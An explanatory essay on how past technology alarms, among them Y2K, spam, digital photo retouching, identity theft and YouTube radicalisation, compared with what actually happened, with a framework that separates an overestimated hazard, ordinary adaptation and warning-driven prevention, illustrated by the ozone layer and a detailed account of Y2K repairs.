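# Technology alarms and how society adapted: Y2K, spam, photo manipulation, identity theft, online radicalisation and the lessons for AI forecasts

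## What is a technology alarm, and what does it assume about society?

A technology alarm is a public warning that a technology will cause serious harm to society, specific enough that people can later compare it with what happened. Spam, or unsolicited bulk email, prompted one. In a June 2003 survey for Pew Research Center's *Spam*, a quarter of American email users said spam had made them use email less. Spam probably made up almost half of all email at the time. Kaspersky (2026), a company that sells security software, put it at 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025, when the total was far larger. Yet email remains an ordinary way to reach an employer, a bank or a school.

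A gap like this between warning and outcome can have several causes. The danger may have been smaller than the people raising the alarm believed. The people it threatened may have protected themselves, as they would have done without any alarm. Or the alarm may have prompted people to act who otherwise would not have. Anyone who judges a new warning by how old ones turned out has to know which cause applied, because only the first is a reason to discount the next warning.

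### Five warnings

Five alarms of the past four decades show how much such warnings vary.

- Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so that 2000 could pass for 1900. This was the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. In early 1999 the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, warned that some disruptions would occur and that some might be significant.
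- Orson Swindle, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, suggested at a congressional hearing in June 2003 that spam was "about to kill the 'killer app' of the Internet". Pew Research Center took the remark as the starting point for its report. The killer app was email.
- In July 1985 Brand, Kelly and Kinney, in *Digital Retouching*, warned that computers had made photographs so easy to alter that nobody could rely on them. The magazine that printed the article, Whole Earth Review (1985), gave it the subtitle "The end of photography as evidence of anything".
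- In May 2002 the US Attorney General, John Ashcroft, called identity theft, the use of another person's details to commit fraud or other crimes, "one of the fastest growing crimes in the United States". The Department of Justice's *Transcript of Attorney General Remarks at Identity Theft Press Conference* (2002) has him estimating 500,000 to 700,000 victims a year.
- In March 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in The New York Times that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century", a line that Gold (2018), in *Recommending Algorithms*, quotes. She had searched the site for political material during the 2016 election. Whatever she looked for, the recommended videos were more extreme, according to the summary of her essay in CJR's *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* (2018).

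Some of these warnings are easier to check than others. The Y2K warning came with a date. Ashcroft gave a number for the present, but his only indication of the future was the phrase "fastest growing". Brand and colleagues presented their prediction through an imaginary lawyer speaking "any day now". Tufekci's "may be one of the most powerful" is the hardest to check, because it includes no quantity or year. The Senate committee also hedged its Y2K warning more than people tend to remember. Its members had no data pointing to nationwide social or economic collapse, and they complained that even reputable news outlets either made too much of a few survivalists or dismissed the problem as a hoax.

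### What the forecaster holds fixed

An alarm has four parts. The hazard is what the technology lets someone do, or what it may cause to fail. The exposure is the number of people or systems it can reach. The response is what those people, and the companies and officials responsible for them, do about the hazard. The harm is the damage that remains after the response.

Ashcroft's press conference covered all four. The hazard, according to Senator Dianne Feinstein, who spoke beside him, was that at least 12 websites sold Social Security numbers and driving licences for about $15. Almost everyone was exposed, because the Social Security number had become, in her words, "a kind of national identifier". She put the average theft at about $18,000 and said victims needed up to two years to recover their identities. For the response, Ashcroft reported 73 prosecutions against 135 people and announced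 a bill for longer sentences.

Hazard and exposure are the easiest parts to project, because a forecaster can extend recent trends such as falling prices, improving machines and growing internet use over the next few years. Predicting how millions of people will respond is much harder, so forecasters often assume, usually without saying so, that people will behave as they do today while capability grows. Some of those who raise alarms do not believe this. They mean that harm will follow unless people act, but they leave out the "unless" because a flat prediction gets more attention.

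*Digital Retouching* contains both the purest form of the assumption and an answer to it. The alarm in its subtitle is much simpler than the views in the article. The imaginary lawyer objects to a photograph of his client in a motel room. He argues that nobody can prove it isn't a fake, so the court must refuse it, along with all film, videotape and audiotape. His argument works only if the judge looks at the picture alone and never asks who took it or where it has been. About a page later, Kevin Kelly abandons that premise. He points out that readers have always known print can lie and deal with it by judging who is speaking, so they would have to learn to judge photographs the same way. Stewart Brand goes further and predicts a specific response. *National Geographic* had shifted one of the pyramids of Giza to fit a cover, and Brand expected that within a year public awareness would force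 the magazine to promise not to alter its pictures electronically.

Economists found the same assumption in forecasts of what global warming would do to farming. *The Impact of Global Warming on Agriculture* (Mendelsohn, Nordhaus and Shaw, 1994) criticised studies that raised the temperature in a crop model and recorded the fall in yield. Critics called this the "dumb-farmer scenario", because the farmer in the model keeps planting much the same crop as it fails. A real farmer whose wheat does badly will at some point switch to corn. If corn suffers too, the land may become pasture, and if it gets too hot for pasture, someone may build retirement homes on it. At each switch, the model still counts the loss on the old crop, but the actual loss is only the difference in value between the old use and the best new one.

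To get round this, Mendelsohn and colleagues compared farmland prices in warm and cool counties, using data from almost 3,000 US counties. Buyers pay for what land can earn in its best use, so these prices already reflect the adjustments that farmers make. Their estimate of the damage from warming was much lower than the traditional one, and in one version US agriculture gained. But the method assumes that every county has fully adjusted to its climate, so it leaves out how long the adjustment takes and what people lose in the meantime.

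Tufekci's warning does not quite fit the pattern, because she did allow for people changing their behaviour, though in a way that makes the harm worse. She compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving sugary, fatty food, and "our tastes adjust" until we want more of it. Her comparison still treats as fixed the company that designs the recommendations and whoever might press it to change them.

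### Adaptation

Adaptation here means any change in tools, rules, institutions or habits that reduces the harm a technology does at a given level of use. Bans and shortages don't count, because they reduce harm only by reducing use. One scheme from AI policy research divides adaptation into three forms.

People can avoid a harmful use altogether. By 2002, for example, the US Social Security Administration had begun to stop printing recipients' Social Security numbers on the outside of the envelopes in which it posted cheques, which made the numbers harder to steal from the post. People can also defend against a harmful use when it happens, as a spam filter does when it catches a message already sent. Finally, they can remedy the damage. The FTC wrote a standard affidavit that victims of identity theft could send to all their creditors, which shortened the process of dealing with each one.

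The reason for an adaptation matters as much as its form. Ordinary adaptation would have happened without the alarm, because the people harmed had reason enough to act. Card companies were losing more than a billion dollars a year to identity theft, by Feinstein's figure, so they had reason to act without a warning from an Attorney General. AOL and MSN, two of the largest internet providers, were already blocking 2.4 billion spam messages a day by the time Swindle spoke. Warning-driven prevention is adaptation that happened because of the alarm. The Senate committee led the effort to pass a law that gave companies some legal protection when they disclosed in good faith how ready they were for 2000, and it is hard to see who would have wanted such a law without the alarm.

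A forecast can also overestimate the hazard itself, an error that neither kind of adaptation explains because it would exist even if nobody had changed anything. Brand gave a reason to suspect this in his own case when he admitted that an airbrush, a darkroom or a pair of posed actors could produce a compromising picture without a computer. Courts had faced such fakes for decades. Computers made them easier to produce, but in 1985 a convincing black-and-white forgery still cost a few thousand dollars by the imaginary lawyer's estimate.

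Suppose a forecaster predicts 100 units of harm and 15 occur. If 70 would have occurred with everyone behaving as before, the forecaster overestimated the hazard by 30 units. Suppose also that people protecting themselves for their own reasons would have reduced the 70 to 40. Those 30 units are ordinary adaptation, and the last 25, from 40 down to 15, are warning-driven prevention. An observer sees the 100 and the 15 but not the 70 and the 40, which describe what would have happened under different behaviour. Most disputes about past alarms are about those two unseen numbers. The forecaster may also have underestimated the hazard. If the true figure was 130 rather than 100, adaptation did more than the gap between forecast and outcome suggests.

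Even the observed figure can mislead, because harm can move to another channel or another victim when someone closes one route. This is called displacement. State laws against spam had this weakness in 2003, because a spammer could cross a state line or move abroad. A state that counted only the spammers inside its borders would have recorded a success while its residents received as much spam as before. Attackers also change their methods. Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, complained in early 2004 that staying ahead of hackers would be easier if they would "do the same stuff they did last year", as CBS News' *Gates* reported.

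The other complication is adaptation lag, the interval between the arrival of a harmful use and the arrival of an effective response. An engineer at the film company Lucasfilm told Kelly that he had seen hackers at MIT altering news agency photographs six years earlier, around 1979. In 1985 *Time* magazine owned a retouching machine but had no written rules for it. The engineer knew of one possible way to detect a forgery, by comparing the background noise in different parts of the image, but knew of nobody using it. The harm from such a delay is easier to count with identity theft. Feinstein had learned of the problem about four years before the press conference, and she said that until recently the crime had "not been taken terribly seriously". At the lower of Ashcroft's estimates, every further year without an effective response meant another half a million victims.

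### Useful warnings and hopeful forecasts

A warning can do good even if its forecast turns out to be wrong. The Senate committee wanted more repair work and better contingency plans, and its members compared Y2K to a winter storm, which sensible people prepare for without being sure it will come. If the preparations worked, the outcome would be milder than the warning, and that would not count against the warning. But the committee expected the federal government alone to spend more than $7.5 billion on Y2K, so whether the warning was useful depends on what that money prevented.

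Forecasters can also err by expecting too much adaptation. At the World Economic Forum in early 2004, Gates promised that "Two years from now, spam will be solved". One method he had in mind was to make the sender solve a puzzle that only a human could manage. Another was to make the sending computer do a small calculation, trivial for a few messages but prohibitive for millions. His favourite was a payment that the recipient could claim from a stranger whose message turned out to be unwanted. Two decades later, almost half of the world's email is still spam. Gates was right that the industry would respond, but he misjudged how soon and how completely. His prediction might look better if we counted only the spam that people read, but he had promised more than good filters.

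The economics of farming has had a similar correction. *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, a 2025 study, uses records for six staple crops in 12,658 regions to measure how much farmers adapt. Under moderate emissions, the researchers project that adaptation and rising incomes will offset 23% of global crop losses in 2050 and 34% by the end of the century. The result does not directly refute Mendelsohn and colleagues, who were measuring the value of American land. Land can keep its value when retirement homes replace wheat, even though less wheat is grown. But the study does show that people may have good reasons to adapt, and decades of notice, and still fall well short. Adaptation was also very uneven. It cut the projected losses for rice by 79% by 2100 and made no measurable difference to wheat. Farmers in hot regions had already learned to cope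 with heat, while the largest projected losses were in mild, prosperous breadbaskets such as the American Midwest, where farmers had little practice at it.

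## How can a prevented disaster be told from an exaggerated one?

When a predicted disaster fails to arrive, the people who prepared for it usually credit the preparation, and the people who doubted it conclude that there was never much to prepare for. The outcome fits both explanations. In spring 2020, the philosopher Maarten Boudry's *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it* described such a dispute as it was happening. Epidemiologists and virologists had been warning since January that the new coronavirus was a severe threat, while sceptics, or "minimalists", had been telling everyone not to worry. If governments contained the virus, few people would die and the minimalists would look right, so the better the containment, the less anyone would learn about how dangerous the virus had been.

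### Two meanings of "prevention paradox"

Successful prevention makes the danger look as if it was never real, which many people call the prevention paradox or the preparedness paradox. A columnist in The Conversation wrote that prevention "succeeds when nothing happens". The columnist added that grateful patients know their doctor's name, but hardly anyone knows who first worked out what causes a disease.

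The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose meant something different when he described a prevention paradox in 1981. He pointed out that a large group at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small group at high risk. In his figures on Down's syndrome, mothers over 45 had a risk of about 35 in every 1,000 births, against 0.7 in 1,000 for mothers under 30. But the younger mothers had 78% of all babies, so they had about half of the babies with Down's syndrome. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, a 2022 article, gives alcohol as another example. Moderate drinkers account for most of the disease that alcohol causes, because there are so many of them.

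A health service that wants to prevent most cases therefore has to reach many people who would have stayed well anyway. If a measure halves a risk of 1 in 10, 20 people have to take it for one of them to benefit. If it halves a risk of 1 in 1,000, 2,000 people have to take it. Doctors call this figure the number needed to treat, and *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* uses it to explain Rose's point that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering very little to each participant.

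Rose's paradox holds even when everyone judges the danger correctly. A large enough trial would show the benefit plainly, but each participant's share would still be tiny. The popular paradox is about whether anyone can see the benefit at all. The two can overlap. Someone who has worn a seat belt for 30 years without a crash has had little benefit from it and no sign that it was worth wearing. But only the popular paradox is relevant to whether a past warning was exaggerated.

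### Warnings that defeat themselves

In the Bible, Jonah runs away rather than tell the people of Nineveh that God is going to destroy their city, because he is afraid that they will repent and God will forgive them. When he finally delivers the prophecy, they repent and God spares the city. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1936 about such self-defeating prophecies, in which people act on a prediction and so make it untrue. In the prevention paradox, onlookers take the failure of such a prediction as proof that it was wrong from the start.

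A warning can also cause the disaster it predicts. If depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, they may rush to withdraw their money and make it fail. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of research on predictions that affect what they predict, notes that content recommendations can fulfil themselves and traffic predictions can negate themselves. Traffic predictions presumably do so because drivers who hear about a jam take another road.

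The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that people's reactions to forecasts made accurate economic forecasting generally impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied that a forecaster could in principle allow for the reaction. Suppose a technology would cause 60 units of harm if nobody published a forecast, and that people frightened by a forecast prevent one unit for every two it predicts. If a forecaster publishes 60, the harm will be 30 and the forecaster will look like an alarmist. A forecast of 40 will be accurate, because people will prevent 20 of the 60 units.

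Such a number exists whenever harm changes smoothly with the forecast and both stay within the same limits, say 0 to 100. Harm cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100, so the two must be equal at some point in that range. The 1954 papers proved that such forecasts exist using fixed-point theorems from topology. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) reports that the field, now called *performative prediction*, has since produced efficient methods for finding them.

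But a forecast can be right in this way and still explain very little. The same paper gives simple examples in which the predictions match the average outcome exactly but account for none of the variation between cases. Similarly, the forecast of 40 is perfectly accurate, but nobody could work out from it that harm would have been 60 without a warning. Even a good forecasting record is therefore poor evidence of how large the hazards were.

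### Dividing up the gap

The earlier example, in which a forecaster predicted 100 units of harm and 15 occurred, used four quantities. With a letter for each, the same sum works for any alarm:

- F is the harm that the forecaster predicted.
- S is the harm that would have occurred had nobody changed anything.
- O is the harm that would have occurred with ordinary adaptation only.
- A is the actual harm.

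The gap between forecast and outcome splits into the same three parts as before:

F − A = (F − S) + (S − O) + (O − A)

F − S is the overestimated hazard, S − O is the ordinary adaptation that the forecast missed, and O − A is warning-driven prevention. If F is 100, S is 60, O is 25 and A is 5, the gap between F and A is 95, made up of 40, 35 and 20 units respectively. A critic who attributes the whole gap to exaggeration is wrong about 55 units, which are harm that people avoided. The warning prevented only 20 of those, so a supporter who credits it with all 95 overstates its effect by 75.

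The formula holds for any values of the two unseen quantities, S and O, so it cannot show which values are right. Very different histories fit the same forecast and outcome, as in the rows below, which all have a forecast of 100 and actual harm of 5.

| What happened | S | O | Overestimated hazard | Ordinary adaptation | Warning-driven prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mixture | 60 | 25 | 40 | 35 | 20 |
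| The hazard was small | 10 | 8 | 90 | 2 | 3 |
| People would have coped anyway | 95 | 10 | 5 | 85 | 5 |
| The alarm prevented the harm | 95 | 90 | 5 | 5 | 85 |

If the hazard was small, it makes sense to give the same forecaster's next warning less weight. If people would have coped without the alarm, the next warning deserves less weight only where the people under threat have as much reason and ability to protect themselves as people did last time. If the alarm prevented the harm, ignoring a similar warning next time could result in 90 units of harm.

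F − S is negative when a forecaster underestimates the hazard, and O − A is negative when the response to a warning does more harm than good, as in the bank run. In a World Health Organization trial, clofibrate, a preventive drug that lowers cholesterol, seems to have killed more people than it saved. Its fatal complications struck only about one patient in 1,000 each year, so they would be very hard to spot without a trial.

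Credit can also be hard to assign. Suppose a bank installs a fraud check for its own reasons, but a law passed after an alarm would have forced it to install the same check anyway. The formula counts the whole saving as ordinary adaptation, because O already includes it, even though the law alone would have achieved as much. The value of O also depends on what "without the alarm" means. If John Ashcroft had not spoken about identity theft in 2002, another official would probably have done so soon afterwards, so his speech surely contributed less than public alarm in general.

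Imagining that today's defences suddenly disappear is not a way to find S either. People who live behind a levee, a bank that holds back floodwater, come to think of the land as safe and build houses on it. If the levee broke now, the flood would destroy houses that would never have been built without it, so the damage would be greater than the harm the levee had prevented.

### Estimating what did not happen

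There are five common ways to estimate S and O. None is reliable alone, but they fail for different reasons, so an estimate is more credible when several agree.

**Places that prepared little.** A place that ignored an alarm still had ordinary reasons to protect itself, so its experience is at best a guide to O, not S. This weakens the argument, often made about Y2K, that preparation seems to have achieved little if places that prepared little came through about as well as those that prepared hard.

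Spillovers can make even O look too low. If a software company repairs its product because customers in one country are worried, and then ships the repaired version everywhere, countries that spent nothing also benefit. Similarly, an unvaccinated child in a well-vaccinated town may never be exposed to the disease, but that doesn't show what would happen if nobody vaccinated. The places may also have differed to begin with, since a country with few computers has little to repair and little that can break.

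Researchers can test a hazard directly by exposing a sample to it and seeing what fails. For altered photographs, they could show people a mixture of real and doctored pictures and count the wrong guesses. Such tests provide evidence about S without needing a country that ignored the alarm for comparison.

Results from a sample are hard to extend to a whole society. A person in a photograph experiment usually cannot ask where the picture came from, as a judge or an editor would, so the experiment leaves out existing safeguards and may overstate S. It can also understate S if faults that are harmless individually do serious damage together. Even an accurate value for S does not forecast what will happen. For example, raising the temperature in a crop model was a direct test, and the "dumb-farmer" objection was to treating the result as the loss that farmers would suffer.

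If harm was already falling before the fix, something else must have been reducing it. Suppose that annual losses from a type of fraud fall from 100 to 90, 80 and 70, that a new law then takes effect, and that losses fall to 60 and 50. Losses fell by ten a year both before and after the law, even though its supporters can truthfully say that they have dropped by more than a quarter since it passed.

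A fall that begins after the fix is better evidence, but it is not conclusive. Duodenal ulcers were uncommon in Britain in 1900 and very common by the middle of the century. By the 1980s they seemed to be disappearing, and Rose wrote at the time that nobody had any idea why. Any campaign against ulcers that started near the peak would have appeared to work. The opposite mistake is also possible. People often act on a warning before the official response is ready, so harm falls before the law takes effect and people don't credit the warning. Warnings also change what people report. If the police start to take a crime seriously, more victims come forward, and the figures can go up while the crime itself goes down.

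**Early failures.** Serious hazards often cause small accidents before large ones, and the small accidents show what happens before anyone has acted. If 6 out of 2,000 unrepaired machines fail, the failure rate is about 0.3%, and anyone who knows the total number of machines can roughly estimate S.

A sample with no failures is harder to interpret. Statisticians use a rule of thumb that if none of *n* independent trials fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. With 300 machines and no failures, the rate could be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a country with a million such machines. The rule also works only if failures are noticed and reported, and companies often have reasons to keep quiet, such as the risk of a lawsuit or the loss of customers. Some hazards also give no early signs, because nothing breaks until a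 threshold or a date arrives, and then many things break at once.

If preparation works, more of it should mean less harm. Epidemiologists look for the same dose-response pattern when they ask whether heavier smokers get more lung cancer. A steady decline in harm from the least prepared organisations to the best prepared would suggest that, without preparation, the harm would have been much greater than it was.

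Comparing organisations that prepared with those that didn't can mislead, because the organisations in most danger tend to prepare the most. For example, a city on a large river might build levees that cut its flood losses from 100 units to 20, while a city on a hill builds none and loses 10. A comparison of only spending and losses would suggest that levees increase losses. Preparation can also look more effective than it was, because rich, well-run organisations may prepare more and would have had fewer problems anyway.

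Medical researchers can avoid both biases by choosing at random who gets the treatment. In a study that Rose worked on, researchers screened about 20,000 London civil servants, identified roughly 1,500 smokers at especially high risk of heart and lung disease, and gave a random half of them advice on stopping. The two halves were alike at the start, so any later difference was probably due to the advice. This method is hardly practical for technology alarms, because governments would have to choose at random who received the warning.

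Comparing dose with response also doesn't work if everyone received the same dose. Rose remarked that if every person smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only inherited differences would separate those who fell ill from those who did not. In Scotland, where almost all the water is soft, he saw no link between soft water and deaths from heart disease, but there was a clear link across the whole of the UK, where water varies much more. Similarly, if an alarm leads every bank in a country to work on the same repairs, a researcher who studies only those banks may wrongly conclude that the work made no difference.

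### The ozone layer

In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh pointed out that people no longer talk about the ozone hole or acid rain, and suggested that neither was ever much to worry about. Scientists have an unusually good answer for ozone, because they have calculated what would have happened if nothing had been done.

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. Laboratory measurements and atmospheric observations later confirmed the link, and international agreements largely stopped production of CFCs and other ozone-depleting chemicals.

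Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world without those agreements. They used a computer model in which the atmosphere's chemistry, winds and absorption of radiation could affect one another, and let production of the chemicals grow by 3% a year. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. The polar losses, which in reality are seasonal, lasted all year. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer in the northern mid-latitudes.

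The simulation also shows that an absence of early failures can be misleading. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone stayed constant until about 2053, so half a century of yearly measurements there would have shown no decline. Ozone then fell almost to zero within five years. The collapse came when the air grew cold enough for a type of chemical reaction that already occurs in the Antarctic ozone hole. The modellers therefore had a real example to work from, even though the reaction had never happened in the tropics.

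Newman and colleagues could do all this because the hazard depended mostly on physics and chemistry, which work the same way with or without a treaty. Their weakest assumption, that production would have grown 3% a year, is about human behaviour. At that rate, production would have grown about twelvefold from 1980 to 2065. At 1%, it would have slightly more than doubled, and the damage by 2065 would presumably have been much smaller.

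Strictly speaking, the result is an estimate of S, because nobody in the simulated world reacts as the ozone disappears. In reality, manufacturers might have switched to cheaper substitutes, or governments might have stepped in once people noticed they were getting sunburnt faster. But CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades, so a late ban would have worked slowly, and ordinary adaptation seems unlikely to have prevented most of the loss. The amount of human harm the treaties prevented is much less clear, because a researcher estimating skin cancers from doubled radiation would have to guess how many people would have started wearing hats and staying out of the sun.

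## Was Y2K prevented or overstated?

Nobody has modelled what would have happened without the Y2K repairs, in the way that Newman and colleagues modelled a world without the ozone treaties. Any judgement therefore has to rely on test results, spending figures and the failures that did occur. On that evidence, repairs probably prevented serious trouble in large date-dependent systems, such as those that run bank accounts, but forecasters greatly overestimated the danger from microchips inside lifts, pumps and factory equipment. Most small firms would probably have coped without preparing.

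### Two-digit years

Many programs stored a date as six digits, two each for the year, month and day, and found the time between two dates by subtraction. For someone born in 1960, a program run in 1999 calculated an age of 99 − 60 = 39. In 2000 the same calculation gave 00 − 60 = −60. Depending on the rest of its code, the program might stop, reject the record, or drop the minus sign and continue with an age of 60.

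Martyn Thomas, who led Y2K services internationally for the consultancy Deloitte & Touche in the 1990s, described actual date errors in his 2017 lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona, in the United States, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds. She was 104, but her birth year was on file as 88, and 92 − 88 = 4. In 2000 a video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for one film, which is 100 years' rental at $2.50 a day. Dates were also sorted wrongly. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept playing the 11 pm news from New Year's Eve because 00 sorts before 99, which made that bulletin appear to be the latest.

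Storing years as two digits made sense in the 1960s, when programmers worked with 80-column punched cards and expensive storage, and few of them expected their programs to last. Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs before he ran the US Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had been proud of the space he saved.

Programmers had two main ways to repair a program. The thorough one was to expand every year to four digits, so that the calculation became 2000 − 1960 = 40. This fixed the fault permanently, but it meant changing every program, file and database that shared the dates, often across several companies at once.

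The cheaper method, windowing, kept the two-digit years and used a pivot year to work out the century. With a pivot of 20, the program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The years 00 and 60 become 2000 and 1960, so the age is again 40. The repair expires in 2020, when the program will read the current year as 1920. Connected systems also have to agree on the pivot. An article in The Conversation describes a window that puts 00 to 50 in the 2000s. A system with that window reads 35 as 2035, while a system with a pivot of 20 reads it as 1935.

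Most of the money went on finding the dates and testing the repairs, according to *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a report for the US Department of Commerce. The railway Union Pacific had 12 million lines of code to check and expected the work to take 100 people a year. Testing mattered because repairs introduced new faults. Some experts found that 5 to 10% of software was still defective after programmers had fixed and checked it.

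The alternative, known as fix on failure, was to repair a system only if it broke. In one survey, about 10% of businesses were taking this approach to equipment with embedded chips, the small processors built into machines.

### What forecasters expected

In a February 1999 report, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem said that planes would not fall out of the sky. It thought a long nationwide blackout unlikely, though it expected some local power cuts. It was much more worried about small organisations. Over 90% of doctors' offices and half of small and medium-sized businesses had yet to address the problem, and in one survey more than 40% of small businesses did not plan to do anything. The committee expected the worst disruption to be abroad.

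The best-known economic forecast came from Edward Yardeni, chief economist at an arm of Deutsche Bank. American Banker's *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug* reported that he had doubled his estimate of the chance of a severe global recession from 30% to 60%. By July 1998 he had raised it to 70%. He told American Banker that the slump could be as bad as that of 1973–74 or worse, and that the US economy could shrink by 5% over one to two years. It might begin before 2000 if banks stopped lending to companies whose computers looked likely to fail, in which case fear of the bug would cause much of the damage.

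Yardeni also said he still hoped that a crash programme of repairs would soften the recession. He therefore expected some response, but assumed it would be too small and too late. By November 1999 few economists agreed with him. Brown and Campbell expected no more than a temporary effect on US growth. They cited a survey of 37 forecasters who on average thought Y2K would add 0.3% to output in 1999, mainly through stockpiling and earlier purchases of equipment, and subtract the same amount in 2000. On 3 January 2000 Yardeni said that if the next few days stayed smooth, "I'll say I was wrong", according to IndustryWeek's *Economist Yardeni Concedes Y2K-Related Recession Unlikely*.

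A single outcome cannot refute a 70% forecast, but the credit squeeze that he thought might start the recession didn't happen either.

The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), recorded hundreds of computer problems since New Year's Day, none of which had caused serious disruption. Some Medicare payments were late and some credit card companies billed customers twice. Abroad, about 900 families in a South Korean town lost their heating, and a pumping station that supplied oil to Istanbul shut down.

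This was close to what most economists had predicted by then, but they were predicting what would happen after the repairs. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's Y2K work, made a much bolder claim about what would have happened without them. In January 2000 he said that if the work had stopped two years earlier, "the world as we knew it would end". USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) reported that he took the quiet New Year as a sign that the work had succeeded.

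### Faults found before the date

The best evidence for Koskinen's side comes from tests in which engineers set clocks forward. In 1997 the car maker Chrysler turned the clocks at one of its assembly plants to 31 December 1999. The security system stopped letting anyone in or out, and the time clocks used for payroll stopped working. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear operator set a reactor's computers forward in the same way, and the reactor shut down. When engineers tested the systems of the Millennium Dome in London, so many errors appeared that they scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them.

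Thomas also describes how testers found faults that would have stopped a British anti-aircraft missile from firing, and others in the steering and fire-detection systems of US ships. About one in ten terminals that took Visa cards could not handle a card expiring in 2000, so Visa asked banks to stop issuing such cards temporarily.

These are direct tests of what unrepaired machines do, and some of the results were alarming. But Thomas lists systems that failed their tests and rarely says how many passed. He heard several of the stories second-hand. He had also sold Y2K services himself, although he concedes that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to some extent. The reactor also failed safely, by switching itself off.

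An accident at an aluminium plant shows the damage an unexpected date fault could do, and how a warning could limit it. The plant's software calculated a date by subtracting the number of days already counted from 366. On 31 December 1996, the last day of a leap year, the answer was 366 − 366 = 0. The program accepted only positive numbers, so it shut down the whole system, which damaged equipment and held up production for a long time. A sister plant in Tasmania used the same software, but staff there heard about the failure in time to override the computer by hand, which saved millions of dollars.

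The work also became much cheaper. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. But it fell to a few pennies because software tools became able to find and fix the dates, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up with United Nations backing and World Bank money. Repairing 12 million lines would have cost $12 million to $24 million at 1996 prices, but only $360,000 at three cents a line. Countries that started late could therefore do in months what had taken others years.

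### The case for leaving most systems alone

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, was worried about Y2K at first. In 1996 he bought a secluded country house with a wood-fired stove and a well, partly because of the bug. In July 1998 he estimated about a 5% chance of serious national disruption, a 15% chance of lesser disruption, a 60% chance of indirect damage from business failures overseas and only a 20% chance of no measurable harm to the economy.

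Then the university surveyed its own equipment. It had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which treated patients, ran particle accelerators, and housed and fed thousands of students. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, reported that most systems were fine, and that most of the faulty ones only needed the date reset by hand. A heart monitor would print the wrong date on a tape, but doctors would file their own report, not the tape. If an electronic door lock failed, someone could fit an ordinary metal one in half an hour. He concluded that none of the bugs would have seriously affected the university's business, even if everyone had ignored them until January.

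In a note introducing *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson put the total cost to the university at under £200,000, or less than £30 for each of its 7,000 employees. He invited other organisations to say how much they had spent and whether they were really so much more complicated.

His conclusion has an important gap, because the survey can't show what would have happened if neither the university nor its suppliers had done anything. All the major equipment that the bug affected, including scanners, would have failed without software patches, which the suppliers delivered in time. The survey therefore shows only that the university's own checking achieved little. Anderson thought the suppliers had patched the machines because customers would otherwise have sued.

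John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had been a public sceptic in 1999, went further in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005). He argued that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted, and that repairing systems only after they failed would have been enough for all but a few critical ones. Computers had always made mistakes, so organisations already knew how to work around them. Engineers also design dangerous equipment to fail safely. For example, the gates at a railway crossing drop if the power goes off.

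He also thought that the lack of serious problems in 1999 should have settled the matter early. Many organisations, some of them badly prepared, began their 2000 financial year during 1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur that year, implying a little under twice as many later. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system by the end of 1999, so Gartner's ratio gave no reason to expect any later.

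This is reasonable evidence against a general collapse, but it is weaker than it looks. The early errors were mostly in forecasting and scheduling, which Brown and Campbell thought less likely to be critical, while many embedded chips would fail only at midnight. There were also failures in late December 1999, when thousands of British shops had trouble taking credit cards because their machines checked dates four working days ahead, which took them into 2000. The United States had already spent most of its Y2K money by the middle of 1999, when Quiggin thinks the evidence was decisive. It was spending about $30 billion a year, out of an eventual total of about $100 billion, so stopping in July would have saved perhaps $15 billion that year.

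Fix on failure also depends on somebody noticing the failure. At the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, a program called PathLAN combined blood results with a pregnant woman's age, weight and stage of pregnancy to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. From January 2000 it got the ages wrong. More than 150 women, most of them over 35, were told they were at low risk when they were at high risk. Nobody caught the error for four months. Four of the women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome and two others had late abortions, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*. The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* reported that the hospital trust ran about 18,000 such tests a year. At that rate, perhaps one result in 40 was wrong during those months. Thomas says the error came to light when a health visitor noticed an unusual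 number of babies with the condition. PathLAN had worked perfectly for the previous decade, so the staff had little reason to doubt it.

### Why managers over-prepared

Quiggin argues that so many companies paid for unnecessary repairs because the incentives all favoured repair. Suppose a repair costs $200,000, and leaving the system alone carries a 5% chance of a failure that costs $1 million. The expected loss from leaving it alone is only $50,000, so the company should not pay for the repair. But a manager who decides against the repair will get little credit for the saving and may lose their job if the system fails. If the manager pays for the repair and nothing goes wrong, everyone can say that the repair worked.

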